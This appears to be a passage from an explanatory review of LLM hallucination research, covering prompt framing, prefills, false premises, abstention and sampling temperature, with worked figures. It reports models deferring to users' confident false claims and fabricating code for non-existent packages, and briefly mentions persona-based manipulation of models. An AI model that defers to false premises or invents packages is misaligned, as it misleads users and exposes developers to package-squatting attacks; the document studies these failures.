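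The pressure should be strongest on base models, which rely on the preceding text for cues about how to reply. Chat models also have other cues, such as the conversation format and any system prompt. This argument is plausible, but it predicts only the direction of the effect. To measure the size, an evaluator would have to ask the same questions with the same number of examples and change only whether one of the examples shows an abstention.

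### Assigned roles

System prompts often begin by giving the model a role, such as "You are a world-class historian". The role adds no historical facts, but it changes which replies fit the preceding text. A world-class historian asked for the date of a battle would usually give one, and the model is less likely to abstain if doing so seems out of character.

Other roles could have the opposite effect. For example, telling a model to act as a reference librarian who never gives a fact without a source could make it decline to answer more often. So it would be a mistake to treat role prompts as one setting with one effect on the hallucination rate.

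In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) list assumed personas, persuasive language and long conversations among the techniques that earlier researchers used to induce unwanted outputs. Much of that research tried to manipulate models, often into producing harmful text. So although it is good evidence that a role can change a model's behaviour, it is weak evidence that an everyday professional role makes fabricated answers more common.

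Some roles also change the task. If a prompt asks the model to write as a boastful professor in a comic novel, the user may want an invented book title. Counting that title as a hallucination would confuse fiction with a failure to abstain. A role counts as prompt framing only if the model still has to give the true answer.

### Prefill

A prefill comes after the instructions, as the start of the answer itself, so the model has to continue from words it did not choose. If the reply already begins "The paper's title is", a title is the most natural continuation, although the model can still write "not known to me".

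Suppose a model opens 80% of its replies to a set of questions with an apology and the other 20% with a direct answer. After an apology it goes on to fabricate something 5% of the time, and after a direct opening 90% of the time. Its overall rate of fabrication is

$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.22$$

or 22%. An evaluator who prefills the direct opening removes the first branch, and the rate becomes 90%. The prefill has not changed how the model behaves after either opening. It has replaced the model's own choice of opening, which was where most of the abstaining took place.

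A model that makes an initial error may go on to produce increasingly elaborate false explanations for it, a pattern called "snowballing" in earlier research that Simhi and colleagues describe. The model may fail to correct itself even when it has the knowledge to do so. A prefill that contains a wrong detail could therefore cause more damage than one that only leads up to an answer.

However, a model doesn't always follow its prefill. When Kazei started Qwen3-1.7B's replies with the opening of an abstention, only about a third ended as abstentions. This experiment pushed a small model towards abstaining, so it doesn't show how strongly a prefill pushes models towards answering.

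### Errors on facts the model knows

The instructions discussed so far mainly affect responses to questions that the model can't answer. Simhi and colleagues studied whether ordinary changes of wording lead a model to give a wrong answer when it knows the right one. They tested three small open models, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on factual questions from two established collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. One question asks for the national animal of Greenland.

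The researchers build a separate set of questions for each model. They first ask each question directly and repeatedly, using both greedy decoding and random sampling. They conclude that the model knows the fact if it is consistently correct, and that it doesn't if it consistently fails. They then put the known questions in other prompts with an equivalent meaning and look for wrong answers. They use straightforward prompts rather than the manipulative kind that people use to bypass safeguards.

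Consistently correct answers are good evidence of knowledge, but the researchers also looked for evidence inside the models by altering their activations, a technique known as steering. Steering can help a model retrieve a stored fact but can't supply a missing one. It reduced errors by as much as 22% on known facts and by less than 8% on unknown facts. This gap supports the division between known and unknown facts, although most errors on known facts remained.

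Simhi and colleagues also divided errors by the model's certainty, which gave four kinds of error. One way to estimate certainty is from the probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the fact | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model lacks the fact | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

They call certainty misalignment widespread and report a frequency of 9% to 43%. This range excludes low-certainty errors, and their introduction gives no denominator for it, so it is not the share of known facts that models get wrong when the wording changes. High-certainty errors occurred in both base and chat models. They also recurred across prompts more consistently than other errors, so rewording the question is not a reliable way to remove them.

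The algebra given earlier treated *k* as a fixed property of the model and assumed that prompts could change only how often it abstained. In this study's experiments, however, the share of questions a model answers correctly also depends on the prompt's wording, so an evaluator cannot assume that every wrong answer under an unusual prompt reveals a gap in the model's knowledge.

Simhi and colleagues count any answer that differs from the reference as a hallucination, so "I don't know" has no separate category. This is workable because the questions are short and have one accepted answer, but the results measure lost accuracy more directly than a tendency to guess instead of abstaining.

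### Does permission to abstain only cost correct answers?

Permission to abstain should reduce wrong answers if demands to guess increase them. A common objection is that it also reduces correct answers, since a model that declines more questions will decline some it would have got right. Wei and colleagues describe the ideal on SimpleQA as answering as many questions correctly as possible while not attempting those on which the model lacks confidence. According to the objection, real models can't distinguish well enough between questions they would get right and questions they should decline.

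How much accuracy a model loses by abstaining depends on how many of the withheld answers would have been right. Kalai and colleagues give SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models that had similar accuracy but abstained at very different rates. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
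| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

The model that abstained on half the questions had 2 percentage points fewer correct answers than o4-mini and 49 points fewer wrong ones. An evaluator who subtracts a penalty for each error would prefer o4-mini only if the penalty were less than about 4% (2/49) of the credit for a correct answer. Under the threshold rule, a penalty of that size corresponds to telling a model to answer whenever it is more than about 4% confident.

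Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show how one model would respond to two prompts. Perhaps gpt-5-thinking-mini could have answered many of the questions it declined. The *Nature* experiment avoids this problem by changing the instructions for the same model. On 61.7% of the questions, GPT-5-mini abstained when allowed to but answered when told to guess. Allowing abstention would prevent as many correct answers as wrong ones only if about half of those extra answers were right. Those correct answers alone would amount to nearly 31% accuracy, more than either model in the table achieved on the whole benchmark, so an even split is unlikely on questions this hard.

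A strongly worded warning against errors is more likely to do more harm than good on easier questions. If a model would get 90% of a set right when made to guess, most of the answers it withholds may be correct. The low-certainty errors in the table from *HACK* suggest the same risk, because they show that a model can encode a fact and still answer with low certainty. Some correct answers presumably also have low certainty, and permission to abstain would remove these first.

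A model that abstains on unanswerable questions gives up no correct answers. Permission to abstain does little when a model is certain of a wrong answer, because a model told to answer only when confident would answer anyway. Simhi and colleagues found a similar weakness in existing methods for reducing hallucinations. Some did well on average but failed disproportionately on high-certainty errors about facts the model knew. A detector they trained specifically on such errors outperformed the general methods by only 1% to 5%.

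## What happens when the prompt already contains something false?

Mount Everbriar does not exist. A model asked for its official elevation can reply that it knows of no such mountain. It can also reply that it doesn't know the elevation, which accepts that the mountain exists but makes up nothing about it. If it gives a figure in metres, it has accepted a false premise (an untrue assumption built into a question or request) and invented a detail. Fan and colleagues used a longer version of this question in their work on HalluHard.

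Graders don't always distinguish between accepting a false premise and inventing details. If a model responds to a false premise with "I don't know its elevation", a grader looking for made-up figures would treat the response as an abstention, while one checking whether the model corrected the user would mark it as a failure.

A prompt can contain a falsehood because the question presupposes it, the user asserts it, or the model produced it earlier in the conversation. The model's earlier errors become part of the prompt because the software resends the whole conversation with each new message.

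### Made-up details in medical cases

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) planted one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition in each of 300 physician-validated simulated patient cases. The cases came in short and long versions with the same medical content. Six models answered under default settings, with a cautionary prompt, and at temperature 0, producing 5,400 outputs, or 300 for each model under each condition.

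On average, the models hallucinated in 66% of cases by default and 44% with the cautionary prompt. GPT-4o had the lowest rates, at 53% and 23%. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) names Distilled-DeepSeek as the worst model, with a default rate above 80%. These figures imply that the other four models averaged about 65% by default. The paper's abstract gives a range of 50% to 82% "across models and prompting methods", but that range must exclude the cautionary prompt, with which GPT-4o's rate was 23%.

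The cautionary prompt was a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. It cut errors by a third on average, and by more than half for GPT-4o. The average reduction is smaller than the "nearly in half" that Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, claims in *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release from Mount Sinai, which ran the study. The reminder gave the models no medical facts, so ignorance alone can't explain the errors it prevented. Setting the temperature to 0 brought no significant improvement, and short cases had slightly higher odds of a hallucination than long ones.

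The rates are harder to interpret because descriptions of the scoring differ. According to the abstract, Omar and colleagues counted a hallucination when a model elaborated on the fabricated detail. Medical Economics gives a broader definition that includes endorsing the detail or treating it as valid. Suppose a case mentions a raised level of an invented blood marker. A model that explains which organ produces the marker has added a false statement, while one that only lists it among the patient's abnormal results has accepted the marker. Both would have hallucinated under the broader definition, so the share of replies that invented something new could be well below 66%. A model that never mentioned the marker would pass, even if it had overlooked it.

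*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) focuses more narrowly on elaboration. Allaf and Ozcan gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which name something that does not exist. Any substantive elaboration on those 45 is unsupported by design, so a grader doesn't need to look up each claim. They also object to counting every unsupported detail equally, because a clinician might act on a fabricated treatment protocol in a way they wouldn't act on a fabricated citation.

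### Requests for software that does not exist

Requests for code can also have false premises. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that no program can satisfy and gave them to 17 open-weight models. Some requests name a package that doesn't exist, and others ask for something mathematically impossible, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. The models wrote hallucinated code for 54% of the requests, refused 31%, and avoided the problem without refusing in the other 15%, for example by correcting a misspelled package name.

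One request asked for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a package that does not exist on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. The user supplied only the name, and DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, invented an installation command, a set of configuration options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models failed on this request. Such replies are a security risk because an attacker can register a non-existent package name and wait for developers to install whatever the attacker has put there.

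Dasu and colleagues presented each request in one of ten framings, which produced the following hallucination rates.

| Framing | Wording | Prompts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | "For our internal docs, write a short … example" | 23 | 64% |
| Migration | "We're modernizing a service and need to …" | 26 | 63% |
| Set task | "Here's a task: … Write the implementation." | 31 | 61% |
| Bare instruction | The task alone | 30 | 58% |
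| Tech lead | "My tech lead asked me to …" | 29 | 56% |
| Deadline | "I'm on a deadline and need to …" | 24 | 52% |
| Pair programming | "Let's pair on this: … You drive." | 24 | 50% |
| Forum question | "How can I …? Minimal working example." | 21 | 49% |
| Casual question | "Quick question, how do I …?" | 30 | 44% |
| Learner | "I'm learning … and want to …" | 32 | 43% |

The researchers conclude that models comply more readily when a request sounds like routine, approved work than when it sounds like an open question. The gap between the documentation framing and the casual and learner framings is 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 34.

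That gap may overstate the effect because it compares framings from opposite ends of a ranking of ten. Each request also appeared in only one framing, so the study never compares the same request across framings. The framings were assigned more or less at random, and their order stayed the same after adjusting for the type of request. But each framing had only 21 to 32 requests, and some requests were much more deceptive than others, with 11 fooling all 17 models and 10 fooling none. A few unusually deceptive requests could noticeably raise the rate for one framing. Testing all 270 requests in all ten framings would take 2,700 prompts per model and would measure the effect much more precisely.

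Differences between prompts explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, and differences between models explained 15%. The 34% covers every difference between prompts, including which package or theorem they involve, so it doesn't measure the effect of framing alone.

### Invented items and obscure real ones

In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more often on invented items and struggled more with obscure real ones. Invented items might seem the most likely to produce fabricated answers, because a model can't have learned any facts about them. For artworks and research papers, they used the same question templates for both kinds of item. For example, one question asks for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another asks which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, an invented work by Aisha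 K. Belmonte.

The researchers suggest that a model is more likely to guess about an obscure item than an invented one because the obscure item has left some traces in the training text, while an invented item typically leaves no consistent trace. This fits the Karpathy example, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to recognise the name but lacked the fact.

The code study seems to contradict this. Its models fabricated code for 94% of the requests that named a non-existent npm package, but for only 14% of those that misspelled a real one, because the models usually noticed the mistake.

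Familiar parts in the invented names could explain some of the difference. `dotenv-vault-lite` contains the name of a real package, `dotenv`, and `serde_ultra` contains `serde`, a real Rust library. These fragments might lead a model to treat the whole name as known. The two experiments also used different models and tasks. "I don't know" is a more natural answer to a question about who represents an artist than to a request for working code. An evaluator could test the effect of the task by asking the coding models a factual question, such as who maintains `dotenv-vault-lite`. If they abstained much more often, the name alone would not explain the 94%.

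Larger models hallucinated less on false premises, but the size of the improvement depended on the kind of premise. Dasu and colleagues found that the hallucination rate on theoretical impossibilities fell from 84% for models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32% for those with at least 80 billion. For plausible but non-existent packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. The smaller models ran with compressed weights and the largest did not, so size may not account for all of the improvement. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a news report on a 2026 study by Omar and others, also describes larger models as generally less susceptible to false medical claims, with exceptions.

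### False claims the user asserts

A user can state a falsehood outright instead of building it into a question. Le Jeune and colleagues tested whether the user's confidence matters, using false or unsupported claims about subjects such as alternative medicine, conspiracy theories and UFO sightings. This was part of Phare, the benchmark that also tested demands for brevity. They put the claims into templates with three levels of confidence:

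- Unsure: "Could it be true that …"
- Confident: "Did you know that …?"
- Very confident: "I firmly believe that … Isn't it obvious?"

Ten of the 17 models were significantly less likely to reject the claims when the user sounded confident or very confident. The largest drop was 15%, but it is unclear whether this figure and the 20% drop for brevity are in percentage points. The affected models included GPT-4o, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and both versions of DeepSeek V3. The effect was not significant for any of the three Claude models, the three Llama models or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

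The models affected by tone were not always the ones affected by brevity. The paper's appendix lists 11 models that did significantly worse under concise prompts, including all three Claude models. It does not list GPT-4o mini or the earlier version of DeepSeek V3, although tone affected both. This contradicts The Decoder's account of which models brevity affected, but the appendix is more reliable because it gives a test result for every model. According to the appendix, brevity also affected all three models Phare used as judges.

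The templates differ in more than the user's confidence. Some very confident ones add a further claim, such as that a clever teacher explained the fact or that all scientists now agree. The unsure ones all include a question asking for the model's opinion, whereas one very confident template is simply "You know," followed by the claim. A model may respond to that as small talk, without checking the claim. The code study had a similar difference between its question framings and its documentation framing, and in both cases an explicit question may prompt the model to check the premise.

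The claims may also have differed between the groups. Most models answered 227 unsure messages and 353 in the two confident groups combined, which would have been 454 if every claim had appeared once at each level. But harder claims in the confident groups probably don't explain the whole effect, because every model received essentially the same messages and Llama 4 Maverick showed almost no difference between the groups (p = 0.99).

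### The model's own earlier errors

HalluHard tests what happens when the false content comes from the model itself. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, each based on the conversation so far, so every conversation has three turns. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of the first three subjects and all 200 on programming.

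Hallucination rates rose in later turns of conversations about law, research and medicine. The researchers attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, since the same incorrect citations often reappeared later in a conversation. For the research questions, they counted how many of the wrong references in a model's first answer appeared again in its later answers.

| Model | Wrong references in first answers | Repeated later | Share |
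|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

GPT-5.2 made far fewer reference errors than GPT-5 but repeated twice as many of them. So a model that makes fewer errors in a single-turn test does not necessarily recover better from the ones it makes.

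Across the seven models, 137 of 1,860 wrong references (about 7%) reappeared in later turns. This confirms that errors can carry over, but it doesn't show how much they contribute to the rise in errors in later turns, because the figures don't include the share of later errors that were repeats. An earlier mistake could also lead to new errors without the same reference reappearing.

The follow-up questions are another possible explanation. Suppose a model's first answer cites a court case that does not exist, and the simulated user then asks what the judge decided in that case. The second question has a false premise, and both the model's earlier text and the user's apparent belief in the case push the model toward treating it as real. Follow-up questions may also ask for finer detail, which would make them harder even if the first answer were correct. Researchers could separate these causes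 by correcting the errors in the first answer, asking the same follow-up question, and comparing the results.

In programming conversations, by contrast, hallucination rates were lower in later turns. Fan and colleagues observe that these conversations tend to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing a particular function, which leaves less room for invention. A single-turn test could therefore understate hallucination in a long legal conversation and overstate it in a long programming one.

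### Fabrication, deference or both?

A model can fail a false-premise test because it doesn't know the premise is false. It can also fail because it defers to the user and accepts a premise it would have rejected if asked neutrally, which researchers call sycophancy. Both failures can produce the same reply, so a single failure rate can't distinguish them.

Comparing tones partly separates deference from ignorance. Suppose a model rejects 85 of 100 false claims when the user sounds unsure and 70 when the user sounds certain. Deference best explains the 15 extra failures, because the model rejected those claims when the user sounded unsure. The 15 claims it accepted in both cases could reflect ignorance or a general tendency to agree. Phare's tone result is therefore mainly evidence of deference. It is weak evidence of fabrication, because a model that replied only "Yes, that's true" would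 fail without inventing anything.

The programming requests involve more fabrication, since a model that complies has to make up commands and options for a package that has none. Dasu and colleagues classified 66% of the hallucinations as confident fabrication with no warning. In another 19%, the response stated that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, but still included the code. These cases suggest deference, or at least a strong tendency to complete the task, because the model had identified the problem. The percentages are approximate, since the automated judge and the human labels agreed on the type of behaviour only 67% of the time.

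Pressure from a boss doesn't seem to explain much of the result. The tech-lead framing had a rate of 56% and the deadline framing 52%, both close to the overall 54%. If authority or urgency were the main cause, these framings should have produced some of the highest rates.

An evaluator could look for deference by asking a neutral question, such as "Is there an npm package called `dotenv-vault-lite`?", and then, in a separate conversation, requesting code that uses the package. A model that answers "no" but still writes the code is deferring. A "yes" is harder to interpret because models may also overclaim when asked neutral questions, as the smaller Gemma 2 model did about unknown entities.

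Some false-premise scores don't measure fabrication. Some of Phare's questions based on satirical articles have a made-up premise, while others are reasonable questions that the source answers with a joke. A model fails a question about the first canine president of the United States if it names any dog. On a question about the second most common cause of death in the country, where the joke answer is yoga, it fails only if it repeats the joke. Le Jeune and colleagues instruct the judges to accept any other answer without checking whether it is true, so a model could invent a cause of death and pass.

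A test in which every premise is false also can't distinguish careful checking from automatic doubt, because a model that disputed everything would get a perfect score. Dasu and colleagues addressed this by including 91 solvable requests that closely resembled impossible ones, for example with a real package in place of an invented one. Across 1,547 responses to these solvable requests, the 17 models wrongly refused only once, so avoiding needless refusals can't explain their failures on the impossible ones. Omar and colleagues planted a fabricated detail in every patient case, so their results can't show how often the cautionary line would make a model question a genuine but rare laboratory test. A hospital would need to know this before adding the line to its own system.

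## Does a higher temperature cause more fabricated answers?

Setting the temperature to zero did not make answers significantly more truthful in Omar and colleagues' medical cases. Evaluators often use this setting because the software picks a model's words partly at random, and they hope that less randomness will mean fewer false answers. A low temperature does make answers more repeatable, but a repeated answer can still be false.

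A higher temperature produces more fabricated answers for some questions and fewer for others. The effect depends on which replies already have a high probability.

### How temperature changes the probabilities

Before each token, a model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, give the version that includes temperature:

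$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the logit of token *i* and *T* is the temperature. At *T* = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities. It is undefined at *T* = 0, where it would divide by zero, so software treats that setting as greedy decoding.

An equivalent form is easier to use by hand. Raise each probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/*T*, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

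$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, so the formula squares them to 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to 94% and 6%. At temperature 2 it takes their square roots, which rescale to 67% and 33%. Temperature changes how often the software picks the first token, but that token remains the most likely at every temperature.

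Freeman and colleagues tested ways of making a model's output more consistent for industrial use. They do not count lowering the temperature as a way to reduce hallucinations, because it can reduce the variation between runs but can't correct missing, outdated or mistaken associations in the model itself.

### Two questions with opposite results

In this example, a model fabricates 40% of its answers to each of two questions at temperature 1. We treat each possible reply as a single token to keep the arithmetic simple.

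- On question A, the model abstains with probability 0.50 and gives the true answer with probability 0.10. Five false answers have a probability of 0.08 each.
- On question B, one false answer has a probability of 0.40, abstention 0.35 and the true answer 0.25.

Changing the temperature gives these fabrication rates:

| Temperature | Question A | Question B | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
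| 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 46% | 29% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 58% | 37% | 47% |

For question A at temperature 0.5, the squared probabilities are 0.25 for abstention, 0.01 for the true answer and 0.0064 for each of the five false answers. The false answers add up to 0.032 out of a total of 0.292, so the model gives a false answer 11% of the time. Abstention is the most likely reply to this question, so a low temperature makes fabrication less likely. On question B, the most likely reply is false. Greedy decoding picks it every time, and a higher temperature makes the other two replies more likely.

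The average fabrication rate across the two questions is lowest at a temperature of 0.5. A benchmark with both types of question can therefore have its lowest rate at an intermediate temperature, and a different mix of questions could change which temperature that is.

The general rule follows from differentiating the softmax formula. If *F* is the total probability of all the false answers, then

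$$\frac{dF}{dT} = \frac{F}{T^2}\left(\bar{z} - \bar{z}_F\right)$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average logit of all the replies, weighted by their probabilities, and $\bar{z}_F$ is the same average for the false replies alone. Fabrication rises with temperature when the false replies have lower logits than the average reply, as in question A. It falls when they have higher ones, as in question B.

The software applies the temperature to each token separately, so temperature zero (greedy decoding) does not guarantee the most probable full reply or a true one. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model abstains 45% of the time, always in a reply that begins with "I", and gives one of several dates 55% of the time, always after the word "In". The most likely date is false and appears in 15% of replies. At temperature zero, the model picks "In" because it is the more likely first token, and then completes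 the reply with the false date. It does this even though, at temperature 1, it abstains three times as often as it gives that date.

In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), a study of GPT-4.1-nano rewriting personal documents, the effect of temperature also changed direction. Without safeguards, the average number of detected hallucinations fell from 2.48 at temperature 0 to 1.80 at temperature 1. With the full set of safeguards, it rose from 0.12 to 0.24. These results are only illustrative, because the standard deviations without safeguards were larger than the averages, and the increase with safeguards was from three incidents to six.

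### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

Top-k and top-p sampling remove tokens from the draw altogether. Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens, however their probabilities compare. Top-p keeps just enough of them to reach a total of *p*, which means few tokens when one dominates and many when the probabilities are spread out. In both cases the software then rescales the probabilities of the set it has kept, *V*:

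$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in V} p_j} \quad \text{for tokens in } V, \text{ and } 0 \text{ for the rest}$$

Neither method consistently raises or lowers the fabrication rate. With top-p at 0.7 and temperature 1, the cut-off for question A keeps the abstention, the true answer and two of the five false answers, which have a total probability of 0.76. The fabrication rate falls from 40% to 0.16/0.76, or 21%. For question B, the cut-off removes the true answer because it is the least likely reply. The false answer and the abstention remain, with a total probability of 0.75, so the fabrication rate rises to 0.40/0.75, or 53%.

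Top-k sampling with *k* = 2 would give fabrication rates of 0% for question A and 53% for question B. With *k* = 1, which is greedy decoding, the rates would be 0% and 100%.

### Thirty-five models at four temperatures

Worked examples can show that a higher temperature may raise or lower the rate of fabricated answers, but not which is more common in real models. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models at temperatures 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with eight runs at each setting. The models answered questions from supplied documents totaling 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens.

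Roig filled a database with facts, then used templates to generate the documents and questions from it. Some questions are about an entity that appears in none of the documents, and others are about a detail that a particular document omits. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong. The database contains everything that is true in this invented world, so a program can grade the answers without another model as judge.

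The study compared temperatures in 90 configurations, each a combination of model, document length and type of hardware. Fabrication was lowest at temperature 0 in 42 configurations (47%) and at one of the three higher temperatures in 48 (53%). Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, and that a temperature of 0 can increase it.

That conclusion is too strong, because the comparison sets temperature 0 against the other three settings combined. If temperature had no effect and all four settings were equally subject to chance, each would come first in about 22 or 23 of the 90 configurations. Temperature 0 came first in 42. On this reading, it is the best single choice of the four, which is nearly the opposite of Roig's conclusion.

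The 42 wins don't prove that a temperature of zero reduces fabrication, though. If raising the temperature steadily increases fabrication in some models and steadily decreases it in others, the winning setting will always be either 0 or 1.0. An even split between the two kinds of model would give zero about half the wins, even if temperature had no effect on average.

The other reason is that chance affects the four settings unequally. At temperature zero, greedy decoding tends to give the same reply in all eight runs, so a lucky or unlucky set of replies doesn't average out. Replies vary more at the higher temperatures, which makes their averages steadier. If those three averages were close, temperature zero would often rank first or last by luck alone.

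Roig could narrow the explanation by reporting how many of the 48 wins went to each higher temperature and how much temperature zero differed from each one. The published table has only the pooled count.

The size of temperature's effect is clearer than its direction. With the shortest documents and each model at its best temperature, fabrication rates ranged from 1% for GLM 4.5 to 78% for Granite 4.0 H Tiny. Document length also made a large difference for some models. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% with 32,000 tokens to 70% with 200,000, while Qwen3 Next 80B's rose only from 7% to 10%.

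For temperature, Roig mainly reports differences in overall accuracy, which also covers questions that have an answer. With the shortest documents, the median gap between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 percentage points, but a few models had gaps of 7 to 9. In one example of fabrication itself, DeepSeek V3.1's rate rose from 7.7% at temperature 0 to 9.8% at temperature 1, with 128,000 tokens on one type of hardware. A gap of this size may not be due to temperature, because Qwen3 235B had rates of 24.0% and 21.6% on two servers of the same type, both at temperature 0.

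The study is a preprint by a single author at the company Kamiwaza AI, and no one has replicated it independently. It covers only open-weight models, English documents and temperatures up to 1.

### Endless loops at temperature zero

Roig found that temperature had a more consistent effect on another kind of failure, in which the model repeats itself until it reaches the output limit. With long documents, this happened most often at temperature 0 in nearly every affected model.

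| Model and document length | *T* = 0 | *T* = 0.4 | *T* = 0.7 | *T* = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

For GLM 4.7, loops were 48 times as common at temperature 0 as at temperature 1, but they still affected fewer than 3% of replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, loops were only about 7 times as common at temperature 0, but one reply in seven got stuck in a loop at that setting. With the shortest documents, most models had almost no loops at any temperature.

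Greedy decoding makes repetition loops hard to escape because it always picks the most probable token. Once repeating a phrase makes another repetition the most probable continuation, the phrase keeps repeating. Sampling at a higher temperature will eventually produce a different token, which can break the loop.

Loops can distort a hallucination rate, even though they are not fabricated answers. Suppose that out of 100 replies, 30 are fabricated and 14 are loops. The rate is 30% if the evaluator divides by all replies and about 35% if the evaluator discards the loops first. If loops become rarer at a higher temperature, the rate over all replies could rise simply because more replies reach an answer, and some of those answers are false.

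### Answers from memory

On HalluHard, which requires models to cite sources, Fan and colleagues varied the temperature for two models without web search. The average hallucination rate barely changed.

| Model | Temperature | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 46.1% | 82.2% | 84.7% | 25.2% | 59.6% |
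| GLM-4.7 | 0 | 67.7% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 59.2% | 77.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.6 | 64.6% | 92.0% | 91.7% | 60.3% | 77.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1 | 69.4% | 92.1% | 90.8% | 57.5% | 77.5% |

GLM-4.7's hallucination rate in legal answers changed the most, and was lowest at a temperature of 0.6 and highest at 1. This is probably not a real trend. Each legal rate is based on up to 1,500 claims, but they come from only 100 conversations, so a few bad conversations could shift the rate by several points.

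Different claims may have been false each time even though the averages were stable. One question could behave like question A and another like question B, and the changes would cancel out. Both models also reason before they answer, so temperature affects the reasoning as well as the final text, and the simple calculations above don't apply directly.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a study of how completely models recall little-known facts, adds four models to this evidence: two Qwen models of about 35 billion parameters, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered the same 1,094 questions at temperatures 0 and 1, with all other settings fixed. The share of questions with complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point in every model, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The comparison is well controlled, but complete recall measures correct answers,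 so we can't tell from it whether the incomplete answers contained more fabrication at the higher temperature.

Older and smaller models seem more sensitive to temperature in some tasks. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' scores for similarity to the reference answer changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 between temperatures 0 and 1, but Falcon-7B's score fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports a similar split on engineering tasks. Temperature barely affected two Gemma 4 models, while the other models did worse at higher temperatures when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning switched on, gpt-oss-20b did better at higher temperatures. These results measure answer quality, so they don't show whether the worse answers were fabrications, omissions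 or faulty calculations.

*Evaluating the Impact of Temperature and Instruction Strategies on Hallucination* (Kabakuş, 2026) compared the effects of temperature and prompt framing on three small models, Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Phi-3 Mini, using questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The prompts had no worked examples, a few worked examples, or an instruction to say "I don't know". Prompt framing significantly affected all three models' scores, while temperature had a comparatively minor effect.

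The result agrees with the other evidence, but the scoring is a poor measure of fabrication. One of the main scores, F1, combines the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. A true reply such as "No, that's a myth" could share hardly any words with the reference, while a false reply can differ from it only in a name. "I don't know" would also score badly, although it fabricates nothing. The best average F1 score was 0.19 out of 1, so even under the best prompts, replies shared little wording with the references.

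### Wrong answers that survive resampling

If fabrication came mainly from unlucky draws, asking again would usually produce a different answer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested this on errors that models made with high confidence. They asked factual questions with greedy decoding and selected wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. For 1,000 such errors from the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, they drew ten new answers to each question at several temperatures.

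| Temperature | Same wrong answer, Mistral-7B | Same wrong answer, Qwen3-8B | Correct answer, Mistral-7B | Correct answer, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 96.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 86.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 49.5% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

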